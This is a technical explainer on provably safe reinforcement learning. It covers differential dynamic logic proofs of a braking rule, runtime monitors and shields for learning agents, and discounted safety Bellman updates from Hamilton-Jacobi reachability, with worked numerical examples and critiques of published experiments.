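The proofs use differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed for hybrid systems. In a hybrid system, a computer makes decisions at separate moments while physical quantities change continuously in between. The logic describes such a system as a hybrid program, which combines a few kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
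| x := ∗ | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true, otherwise abandons the run |
| α ; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | lets x follow a differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |

Several of these statements leave a choice open, so one program can have many runs. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that it is true after at least one. A safety claim then has the form

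Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)∗] Safe

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, it satisfies Safe however often the controller acts and the physical system (the "plant") responds.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a small example in which a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. The same model fits the car in front of the wall, with d for the distance left and v for the speed:

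- Init: A, B and T are positive, and v²/(2B) ≤ d
- Ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?G ; a := A)
- Plant: t := 0 ; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
- Safe: d ≥ 0

The controller may always brake at B, but it may accelerate at A only if the condition G is true. It must decide again within T seconds, as measured by the clock t. The requirement v ≥ 0 means the brakes can stop the car but not push it backwards.

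### The braking theorem

The theorem states that the car never hits the wall if G is the condition

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + v·T)

The right-hand side is the distance the car covers if it accelerates for the whole control period and then brakes to a halt. In T seconds it travels v·T + A·T²/2 and reaches speed v + A·T. It then needs another (v + A·T)²/(2B) to stop. Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the formula. For the car at 10 m/s, with A = 2, B = 5 and T = 1, the distance is 10 + 1.4 × 11 = 25.4 m, which is why the filter rejected acceleration at 20 m.

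The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and still holds after every pass through the loop. The invariant here is v²/(2B) ≤ d, which is the car's viability kernel written as a formula. It holds at the start because Init includes it, and it implies d ≥ 0 because v²/(2B) is never negative.

The remaining step is to show that both actions preserve it. Full braking does, since it leaves the spare distance unchanged. If the car accelerates for a time t, the distance covered plus the new stopping distance is v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·t²/2 + v·t). This sum grows with t, so it is largest at t = T, where G guarantees it is at most d. The argument holds for every t up to T, so it covers every instant of the drive.

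### Checking the proof in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The user supplies the formula and the invariant, and the prover breaks the program down using a fixed set of axioms. To prove [α ∪ β]P, for example, it must prove both [α]P and [β]P, and after a test ?G it can assume G. Motion at constant acceleration has a polynomial solution, and substituting it leaves only statements about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide.

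Many systems have differential equations without such a solution. The general problem is undecidable, as Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS*, so developers combine automatic search with manual steps written in Bellerophon, a scripting language.

A machine-checked proof is useful because these conditions are easy to get slightly wrong. In one extension, Feng and colleagues use the example of a train that can choose any acceleration between −B and A. If the train's parameters are known exactly, their condition is G with the chosen acceleration in place of A. This appears to be too lenient for gentle braking at low speed. A car moving at 1 m/s, 11 cm from the wall, can stop in 10 cm with full braking. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 cm, so the car would hit the wall, but the condition allows it because the formula continues the deceleration for the full second, as if the car stopped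 and then reversed. KeYmaera X could not prove this version, since it is false. Adding a separate case for cars that stop within the control period would fix it. The model with only two actions doesn't have this problem.

The prover is a program and could contain errors, so Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, verified KeYmaera X in a second prover, Isabelle/HOL. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes the resulting tool, a verified checker for proofs that KeYmaera X exports.

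### Two monitors from one proof

The proved controller permits several actions and doesn't rank them, so an agent can learn which one earns the most reward. ModelPlex, a procedure from Mitsch and Platzer (2016), connects the agent to the proof by turning a proved formula into tests that run while the machine operates. It starts with a question of the ⟨α⟩ kind, namely whether any run of the model leads from the state before to the state after. KeYmaera X simplifies this question until only arithmetic on measured values remains, and proves the resulting test correct. Some simplifications make the test stricter than the model, so it can raise false alarms, but a pass still guarantees safety.

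The controller monitor checks each proposed action. For the car, it accepts braking at B, and acceleration at A if G holds. The model monitor checks the result after the action. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² for one second from 10 m/s, its new speed should be exactly 5 m/s and it should have travelled 7.5 m.

No real car will match those figures exactly, so a usable model has to include some disturbance. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add an unknown term to the car's acceleration and assume only that it lies within fixed limits. The condition for accelerating must then cover the worst case, which is stronger acceleration followed by weaker braking. If the disturbance can reach 0.5 m/s² either way, the car needs 28.6 m instead of 25.4 m, but any speed between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s after the one second of braking is now consistent with the model.

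The model monitor detects a mismatch only after it has occurred. Suppose the model contains no disturbance and the real brakes deliver 4.9 m/s². If the car starts 20 m away, coasts for one second and then brakes for another, the monitor raises the alarm at a measured speed of 5.1 m/s, when the car has 2.45 m left but needs 2.65 m to stop. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after an alarm only if the deviation from the model has a known bound, so that the designer can leave enough margin for a fallback action. Without such a bound, the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the system safe. The monitors also check only sampled states, so the same kind of bound has to cover what happens between samples.

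### What the agent does when the model fails

Justified Speculative Control applies the two monitors in order. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the previous state, the previous action and the current state fit the model. If they do, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the safety formula is valid and every transition fits the model, then every state the agent visits is safe. If a safe fallback policy is known, the theorem also covers the policy extracted after training.

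Fulton and Platzer's approach is unusual in letting the agent take any action once observations contradict the model. The argument for this is that the list of safe actions comes from that same model, so obeying the list may be no safer than ignoring it. This is convincing if the model is badly wrong, but if a car's brakes are 2% weaker than expected, full braking is still the sensible choice, and ModelPlex's original design would have triggered it. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields also stop restricting the agent when their abstraction fails, but as a side effect of the construction, whereas Fulton and Platzer chose this deliberately.

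The restriction resumes as soon as a transition fits the model again, but the proof applies again only if the car is also back in a state that satisfies the invariant. If a fault has pushed the car too close to the one in front, it may still crash even while following the equations perfectly from then on.

During these periods, a second version of the algorithm rewards the agent for reducing the difference between the observed state and the predicted one. The reward is meant to bring the system back to conditions that the model describes.

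### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. The agent used Q-learning on a grid of distances and speeds. After training, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states, having left out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. They repeated the experiment with an unmodeled fault that moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability.

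| Result after 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified Speculative Control, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Plain Q-learning, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control, with faults | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Plain Q-learning, with faults | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

With an accurate model, the restricted agent never reached an unsafe state in training either. Fulton and Platzer write that it also fell behind less often than the plain agent, but their table shows it falling behind more than five times as often. It followed the leader steadily from 3.7% of the starting states, against 0.6% for plain Q-learning. In most of the cases where the plain agent crashed, the restricted agent lost the leader instead. The safety formula allows this, since a car that drops far back never hits anything. The comparison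 is also weak because the plain agent still crashed from 82% of its starting states, so it had barely learned the task.

The version that rewards a return to modelled conditions reduced the number of crashing states slightly when faults were rare and somewhat more when they were common. The number fell from 3 to 2 at a fault setting of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25% and from 41 to 34 at 50%.

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests using the same kind of measure in ordinary training. The distance between an action and the edge of the proved limits could become part of the reward, so that the agent learns to avoid interventions without crashing first. To encourage progress, he proposes proving that a system can reach its goal, because such a proof often contains a function that measures progress and could also contribute to the reward.

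A follow-up by Fulton and Platzer, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), replaces the single model with several and selects between them while the agent runs. The agent must obey the proved limits of every model that observations haven't ruled out. Suppose the brakes deliver either 5 or 4 m/s². At 20 m and 10 m/s, coasting is safe under the first model but not the second, so the agent has to brake. After one second its speed is either 5 or 6 m/s, which rules out one of the models. If the true model is in the set, observations never rule it out, so its limits always apply. This guarantee doesn't cover faults that none of the models include.

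### Learning from camera images

All of these monitors need the car's position and speed as numbers. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to an agent that receives only images, using a system called Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL).

VSRL trains an object detector before the agent starts learning. Training the detector requires only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with rotations and reflections, so their correct positions are known in every image. The detector is a small neural network. For each point of a coarse grid over the image, it estimates the probability that an object of a given type is centred there. It also estimates a small offset to correct for the coarseness of the grid.

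During reinforcement learning, a controller monitor derived from a proof in differential dynamic logic uses the detected positions to check each action. If the monitor rejects an action, VSRL replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The agent learns from the whole image, so only the hazards need a detector, and the agent can learn to collect objects that the detector was never trained to find.

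The proved condition includes a margin for errors in the detected positions. Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with the braking rule. If each of two positions can be wrong by ε/2, the distance between them can be wrong by ε, so the rule subtracts ε from the available distance. With ε = 1 m, the car would need more than 26.4 m to be allowed to accelerate. The signs in the printed example make the vehicle move away from the obstacle. KeYmaera X would accept that theorem because it is true, but the theorem would not cover braking. The cruise-control and navigation experiments used other models, which earlier work had verified.

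### What the theorems assume about the detector

The safety theorem states that every state of a run is safe if four assumptions hold:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within ε of its true position in every image.
- The run starts in a safe state, and safe actions always lead to states with another safe action.
- The model of the environment predicts every change that can occur.
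- The abstract model of the controller covers everything the agent can do.

The assumptions about the detector are demanding, although Hunt and colleagues describe them all as mild. If the detector misses an obstacle in a single frame, the first assumption fails and the monitor treats the space as empty. Nobody has proved that the network's error stays within ε. It was trained to minimise the average error on artificial images, which does not limit the worst error.

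The theorem's conclusion also concerns the detected positions, so it guarantees safety for the real objects only if the margin in the safety condition covers the detection error. Similarly, the third assumption requires the model to predict how the *detected* positions change. If the detector places an obstacle slightly too far away in one frame and slightly too near in the next, the detected distance jumps in a way the equations of motion don't allow. A margin on distance alone does not satisfy this assumption. The model would have to include the jitter as a disturbance, like the one in the car's acceleration.

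The second theorem states that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment, then with VSRL it converges to the best safe policy. The proof treats the monitor as part of the environment. A safe policy behaves identically with and without the monitor, since the monitor never intervenes. Any other policy behaves like the safe policy that spreads the probability of the rejected actions evenly over the accepted ones. The best policy in the monitored environment therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original.

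"Safe" here means that the detector and monitor accept every action taken, so if the detector reports obstacles that don't exist, the best achievable reward falls but the theorem still holds. The argument also depends on the algorithm converging in the monitored environment, which is a different learning problem from the original one.

### VSRL in four environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that VSRL also uses internally, in four environments. In XO, the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols. The second environment is cruise control, and in the third the agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The fourth, pointmesses, rewards the agent for cleaning up messes but creates new ones whenever it hits an obstacle, so an agent could earn more by causing collisions and cleaning up afterwards.

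| Environment | PPO: final reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: final reward | VSRL: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

These are medians over at least four runs, with unsafe actions counted over all of training. VSRL avoided every violation with almost no loss of reward, and in cruise control it nearly doubled the reward. The last two rows are weaker evidence about performance because both agents struggled to learn those tasks. This also makes the pointmesses result a poor test of whether VSRL achieves high reward when unsafe behaviour increases reward. The scenes were also simple drawings in which each object always had the same size, so they were close to ideal for the detector.

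### Limits that widen as the agent learns

The worst-case assumptions in a fixed proof stay the same even as the agent gathers data. For example, an agent that has to allow for braking at only 4 m/s² must still do so after a thousand stops at 4.9 m/s². Feng and colleagues avoid this by proving the safety formula once with symbols in place of the bounds, then using measurements to set the symbols' values while the system runs.

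In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The proof uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ to calculate the weakest braking the train could have. As the bounds tighten, the guaranteed braking gets stronger and the controller permits more actions. If the car's guaranteed braking rises from 4 to 4.8 m/s², the distance it needs to coast for a second at 10 m/s and then stop falls from 22.5 to 20.4 m. The prover must also confirm that tighter bounds never shrink the invariant set. Otherwise, new information could turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

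The unknown can also be a whole function. For example, a train on a track of unknown slope gains or loses acceleration depending on where it is. The designer supplies a worst-case slope and a number k, which limits how much the effect can change per metre. The bound at any place is then the value measured at another place, plus k times the distance between them, plus an allowance for noise.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the designer accepts a one in ten million chance that the bound is wrong. A single measurement then needs an allowance of 0.52 m/s². Averaging 25 measurements from the same spot reduces the allowance to 0.10 m/s². On a real track the measurements come from different places, so averaging more of them reduces the noise but includes more distant points. The best number to average depends on the track, and the agent can learn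 it.

The accepted chance of error is deducted from a fixed safety budget. Feng and colleagues prove that with a budget of ε, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most ε, however long it runs. Risk accumulates only when the system draws conclusions from noisy data, so once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the agent can continue indefinitely. This is weaker than the hard guarantee of the original braking theorem but stronger than a limit on the risk per step.

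The statistics would be invalid if the agent could pick favourable measurements. For example, an agent that measured the slope 20 times and kept only the lowest reading would underestimate the slope. The system therefore hides the measured values from the part of the agent that decides which measurements to combine. It also never reuses a measurement in a later control period, because the agent's next position may already depend on its value.

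Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield in four simulated tasks. In the first two, one train hauls goods up and down the same hill, and another meets new tracks with different slopes. In the third, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge in the dark. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid an intruder that may or may not be following the standard collision-avoidance rules.

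| Task | Return: no shield | Return: fixed shield | Return: adaptive shield | Training crashes: no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on new tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on new tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

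The figures are averages over three runs, and neither shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered at least half of the return lost with the fixed one. The robot could not learn to cross the river with the fixed shield, which could not use what the lamp revealed. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The failure-probability budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode in every task except the train on one hill. Over 4,000 episodes, about the length of training for the train on new tracks, this allows a total failure probability of 0.04%.

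The shields added at most 15% to the running time of training, because most of the work goes into the proofs. Of the 32 statements to prove in the case studies, KeYmaera X handled 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Choosing the model takes more judgement, because someone has to know how the sensor noise behaves and how abruptly the slope can change. If the real track has a sharper bend than k allows, the agent's bounds can be wrong far more often than the safety budget permits.

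## Learning a safety value for every state with the safety Bellman update

Someone had to find the condition v²/(2B) ≤ d before KeYmaera X could verify the braking rule, and most systems have no formula that simple. Shields don't need a formula, but they need a finite model. An agent can instead learn the safe set from experience, much as Q-learning learns returns. It estimates a safety value for each state, and the sign of that value shows whether the state is in the viability kernel.

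This kind of learning provably converges when it uses an exact table of values. Large problems require a neural network instead, and the proof doesn't cover the network's errors.

### The worst margin on the safest run

The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin g that the system will meet from state s onwards if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(s_t) ]

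If V(s) is zero or more, some policy avoids failure forever, and if it is negative, every policy eventually fails. An ordinary return adds up rewards, so a long safe stretch can outweigh a crash. V(s) is instead based on the minimum safety margin along a trajectory, which is negative if there is even one crash.

For the car in front of the wall, V is the distance left after braking fully to a stop, d − v²/10. At 20 m and 10 m/s, V is 10 m. At 5 m and 10 m/s, it is −5 m, if the car can continue past the wall in the model.

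Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that computes this value for systems in continuous time. It treats safety as a game in which the controller picks an action a and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, does its worst within fixed limits. If the state changes at the rate f(s, a, w), the value satisfies

0 = min{ g(s) − V(s), max over a of min over w of ∇V(s) · f(s, a, w) }

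Here ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Under the equation, V equals g if the worst moment is now, and if the worst moment lies ahead, V stays constant while the controller acts as safely as possible. For the car, V changes at the rate −v − va/5. At 10 m/s, full braking keeps the spare distance constant, coasting uses up 10 metres of it per second, and accelerating at 2 m/s² uses up 14.

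Grid methods for this equation work only up to about six dimensions, but Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, list learned versions for much larger problems, including one with 18 dimensions and one with 112, most of them lidar readings. These are the sizes of the problems people have tried, and they don't show that the learned values were correct.

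### An update that any low constant satisfies

In discrete time, the worst margin of a run is either the present one or the worst one still to come. This gives the undiscounted safety Bellman update:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the available actions. If the model is known, we can compute V by starting from V = g and repeating the update. After k rounds, V(s) is the worst margin over the next k steps, and it falls towards the correct value as k grows.

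The update can get stuck with other first guesses. Suppose margins range from −1 to 1 and the first guess is −100 everywhere. The smaller of g(s) and −100 is always −100, so the update changes nothing and every state appears unable to avoid failure. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that any constant below every margin is a fixed point of the update.

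The problem arises, for example, when a car stays parked 1 m from the wall. Its next state is the same as its present state, so the rule becomes V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. Noisy samples can push the learned estimate too low, and the rule then does nothing to raise it.

Ordinary Q-learning avoids this because its update is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. The undiscounted safety update is not a contraction, since the guesses −100 and −200 stay 100 apart no matter how many times the update runs.

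### The discounted update and why it converges

Akametalu and colleagues introduced a discounted version of the problem, and Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning with this update:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts. For the parked car, the rule becomes V = (1 − γ) + γ min{1, V}, and the only solution is V = 1.

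To see that this update is a contraction, suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most e in every state. Take the action whose outcome has the highest value under V. The value of its outcome under W is at most e lower, so the maximum under W is at most e below the maximum under V. The same argument with V and W exchanged shows that the two maxima differ by at most e. Taking the minimum of each with g(s) cannot widen this gap. Multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γe, and the term (1 − γ)g(s) cancels because it is the same for both guesses.

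There is therefore only one solution. If there were two with a gap of e between them, the update would leave both unchanged while shrinking the gap to γe or less, which is possible only if e is zero. Repeated updates converge to this solution from any first guess.

An agent without a model can learn from single transitions, as in Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a) ]

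Fisac and colleagues compared the results with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. As with ordinary Q-learning, convergence requires trying every action in every state, so the method suits simulators better than real machines. Training can also use recorded data, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) does for cars.

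### How discounting makes doomed states look safe

The discounted value can be higher than the true value but never lower, because the update mixes in the current margin, which is at least as high as the lowest margin from then on. When the discounted value is higher, the agent may mistake a state where failure is unavoidable for a safe one.

Suppose every state has margin 1 until the system fails, and failure has margin −1 and lasts forever. A failed state then has value −1. Each step further back moves the value closer to 1 by the factor γ, so a state that must fail after exactly k steps has value

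V = 1 − 2γ^k

The true value is −1 for every k, but the discounted value becomes positive once γ^k falls below one half. At γ = 0.9, a doomed state seven steps from failure has value 0.04 and looks safe. At γ = 0.99, the same error starts at 69 steps. A controller that acts 100 times a second covers 69 steps in 0.69 seconds, which is less warning than many vehicles need.

| γ | Doomed states look safe from | Rounds of updates to cut the error by a factor of 1,000 |
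|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 66 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 688 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 6,905 |

With a higher γ, the error appears only in states further from failure, but learning is proportionally slower. A larger margin in the states before failure makes the error worse. If those states have margin 10 instead of 1 and failure still has −1, the value k steps before failure is 10 − 11γ^k, and at γ = 0.99 the error begins only 10 steps before failure.

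*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) replaces the margin with 1 for safe states and 0 for failed states. The discounted value is then exactly the probability of staying safe until an episode of random length ends. A state from which a crash in k steps is unavoidable still scores 1 − γ^k, because the episode might end before the crash. That score is correct for episodes that may end early, but a state-wise constraint has no time limit.

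### Requiring the system to reach safety

The error changes direction if the system has to reach a target, such as standing still in front of the wall, instead of merely surviving. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, add a second margin ℓ(s), which here is zero or more inside the target and negative outside. The discounted reach-avoid update is

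V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ g(s), ℓ(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) } }

If the episode ends early and the system is not yet in the target, this update counts that as a failure, whereas the earlier update counted it as survival. Discounting can therefore only make the estimate more pessimistic.

Suppose both margins are 1 in good states and −1 in bad ones. A state that can safely reach the target in k steps has value 2γ^k − 1. At γ = 0.99, this value is positive up to 68 steps away. From 69 steps on it is negative, so the agent wrongly treats the state as unable to reach the target safely. A state that really can't reach the target safely has value −1 at any distance. Hsu and colleagues prove in general that the discounted set lies inside the true one for every γ, and that it approaches the true one as γ approaches 1 under mild conditions. They also prove that reach-avoid Q-learning converges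 under conditions like those of ordinary Q-learning.

The guarantee covers a run only until the system reaches its target. Hsu and colleagues note that a system may reach its target from a state where permanent safety is impossible. Lasting safety requires a target in which the system can stay, like the terminal set in Kim and colleagues' definition of a backup policy. Such a target is easy to design for a car, which can park, but harder for an aeroplane, which can't stop in flight.

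### The safety value as a constraint on the task

An engineer can build a safety filter from a learned safety value. They can also use the value as a state-wise constraint in the task's learning problem, so that a single policy learns to be both safe and useful.

For this purpose the maximum in the update has to go, because it describes the safest possible policy, which for the car means braking all the time. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate the agent's current policy π instead:

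V^π(s) = min{ g(s), V^π(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows from the policy's own action. The agent maximises its return subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0 in every starting state from which safety is possible. In the other starting states, it only minimises the worst violation. The agent can pursue reward inside the safe set and must take the safest action only at the set's edge. If the starting states include the whole viability kernel, any policy that meets the constraint stays safe when it starts anywhere in the kernel.

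Yu and colleagues enforce the constraint with Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights adjusted during training. A constrained MDP needs one weight for its average cost, but here each state has its own weight λ(s), and the agent maximises its return plus λ(s)V^π(s), averaged over starting states. While V^π(s) is negative, the weight rises and safety counts for more in the objective. While it is positive, the weight falls towards zero. If safety is impossible from s, the weight would rise forever, so the algorithm caps it at a large number. With a high enough cap, the penalty outweighs the return in those states, and the agent minimises the violation there even though nobody identified the kernel in advance.

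The policy may break the constraint while the weights are still rising, so this method aims for safety after convergence. Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve. They assume that each action has only one possible outcome.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the worst violation gives the agent too little to learn from. For example, a robot three metres inside a forbidden zone has a worst margin of −3 whether it leaves at once or moves to two metres inside and stays there forever, so its safety value is no higher if it leaves. Their method, RESPO, adds up discounted violations instead. If each violation is measured as depth in metres and γ = 0.99, the sum is 201 for staying and about 6 for leaving through depths of two and one metres.

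Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems, the best policy returns to the safe set whenever possible if γ is close enough to 1. With a smaller γ, the policy may stay outside the safe set when the way out passes through worse violations. Suppose a robot is one metre deep in the unsafe region and must spend ten steps at five metres to get out. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of its depths is 30 if it leaves and 10 if it stays, so it stays. At γ = 0.99, the sums are 48 and 100, so it leaves.

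RESPO also handles random outcomes. It learns the probability φ(s) of ever violating the constraint, which is 1 in a violating state and otherwise the average of φ over the next states. If even the safest policy has a 0.2 probability of violating the constraint from some state, the objective there gives weight 0.8 to the return and 0.2 to reducing violations. The rule for φ has the same weakness as the undiscounted safety update, since setting φ = 1 in every state also satisfies it.

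### Why the learners need different speeds

The contraction proof covers one value with a fixed target. In reachability-constrained learning, the safety value depends on the policy, the policy depends on the weights, and the weights depend on the safety value. If a weight rises because of an outdated safety estimate, the policy may become too conservative, which makes the weight fall again. This cycle can continue indefinitely if all three are updated at the same speed.

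Convergence proofs separate the learners' speeds through their step sizes. For example, the fast learner might use a step size of n^−0.6 at update n and the slow one 1/n. Both shrink slowly enough for learning to continue and fast enough for noise to average out, but the slow learner's step size shrinks faster. After 10,000 updates, its steps are 2.5% as large as the fast learner's. The slow learner hardly moves while the fast one learns, so the contraction argument applies to the fast learner, and the slow learner can be analyzed as if the fast one had practically converged. The value estimates usually move fastest, the policy more slowly and the weights slowest.

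### One value for the task and for safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, do without penalty weights and combine the task and safety in a joint value Q. Leaving out the disturbance and the average over random outcomes, their update is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′), Y(s, a) }

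Y(s, a) is the discounted safety value of taking action a and then following the current policy. The agent learns Y alongside Q and uses it as a ceiling on the task value. If an action leads to failure and Y is far enough below zero, Q is negative too, however large the reward. Since rewards are never negative, a safe action then has a higher Q. When the margin and the ceiling are high enough to have no effect, the formula reduces to the ordinary Q-learning target, r + γ max Q.

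The ceiling must be very high to avoid limiting the task values. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, task values can reach 100, while the margin of a car close to the wall may be 0.1. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a factor K. A value of (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ) is large enough, where R is the largest reward and δ is the lowest safety value of any safe policy inside the kernel. For δ = 0.1, this gives K = 1,010. If the kernel includes a car standing with its bumper against the wall, δ is zero and no finite K is enough. In that case, the loss of return approaches zero as K grows, provided that requiring a tiny extra margin reduces the return only slightly.

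For finite tables, Rao and colleagues prove that the update of Q is a contraction while Y stays fixed, and that the update of Y is a contraction while the policy stays fixed. The combined update is not necessarily a contraction. If two actions have joint values of 5.00 and 5.01, for example, a small correction can reverse their order and change the policy for which Y must be learned. The method therefore uses larger step sizes for Y than for Q. With this separation of step sizes and some further conditions, the policy stays inside the viability kernel and its return converges to the highest return any safe policy can achieve.

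Both theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. The safety theorem assumes that learning starts close to a table in which every safe action has a value of zero or more and every unsafe action has a value below zero by a fixed amount. Any table that close already ranks the safe actions above the unsafe ones. The theorem shows that further learning preserves this ranking, but not that an agent will find it from an arbitrary start. The convergence theorem likewise assumes that learning settles near such tables.

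Another assumption requires Y to be clearly negative for every action that could leave the kernel. But Y is discounted, so in the earlier example at γ = 0.99, it is positive if failure is 69 or more steps away. Y also averages over random outcomes, so an action with a 1% chance of immediate failure (−1) and a 99% chance of a safe state (+1) averages 0.98. No choice of K helps, because scaling doesn't change a sign. The guarantee therefore applies only where unsafe actions lead to failure soon and with substantial probability.

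### What the neural version achieved

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues built JointSAC, a neural-network version, and tested it on 11 simulated control tasks in which an adversary tries to disturb the agent. Their baselines included a safety filter and PPO-Lagrangian, which puts a single penalty weight on the average cost. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode for five of the tasks, from 1,500 test episodes each.

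| Task | JointSAC: reward | JointSAC: cost | Safety filter: reward | Safety filter: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| Ant with speed limit (v0) | 941 | 0.00 | 674 | 0.05 | 113 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit (v1) | 2,238 | 0.00 | 1,152 | 0.00 | 2,296 | 0.36 |
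| Walker with speed limit (v1) | 2,057 | 0.02 | 576 | 0.21 | 1,178 | 1.52 |

JointSAC earned the highest reward in six of the 11 tasks. In four of the others, every method with a higher reward also had a higher cost, and the fifth was an inverted pendulum that several methods solved almost perfectly. This is a good result for a method without an external filter, but JointSAC's cost was above zero in four tasks. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, the hopper's average of 0.03 amounts to about 45 violations in 1,500 episodes.

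Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the safety proof doesn't hold under neural approximation. They report that a very large K can make training numerically unstable, so they set it as high as they can while keeping training stable. The experiments support the design of the update but don't prove the theorem for neural networks.

### Updates that keep the sign right

Several recent methods aim to remove the discounting error at its source. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a discount and take the smallest result. A positive factor can't change a sign, so a future failure always counts as negative. They work out the case of reaching a target. For avoiding failure in discrete steps, the same idea gives

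V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max V(s′) }

This is a contraction by γ, and the state k forced steps from failure now has value −γ^k, which is negative for every k. But the value no longer measures how safe a state is. Over an unlimited horizon, every safe state has value exactly 0, because positive margins are discounted towards zero the further in the future they occur. Akametalu and colleagues had considered this form in 2018 and rejected it for that behaviour. Distant failures are also hard to detect. At γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps away gives a value of −0.0066, which an error of 0.01 in the network's output could easily hide.

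*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses reachability of a set as a running cost. The total cost is negative exactly for the states from which the system can enter the set, and its update is also a contraction. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a discounted reward for arriving safely at a base set, which is positive whenever safe arrival is possible. Both values have the correct sign in theory, but discounting again makes them very small when the events are far in the future.

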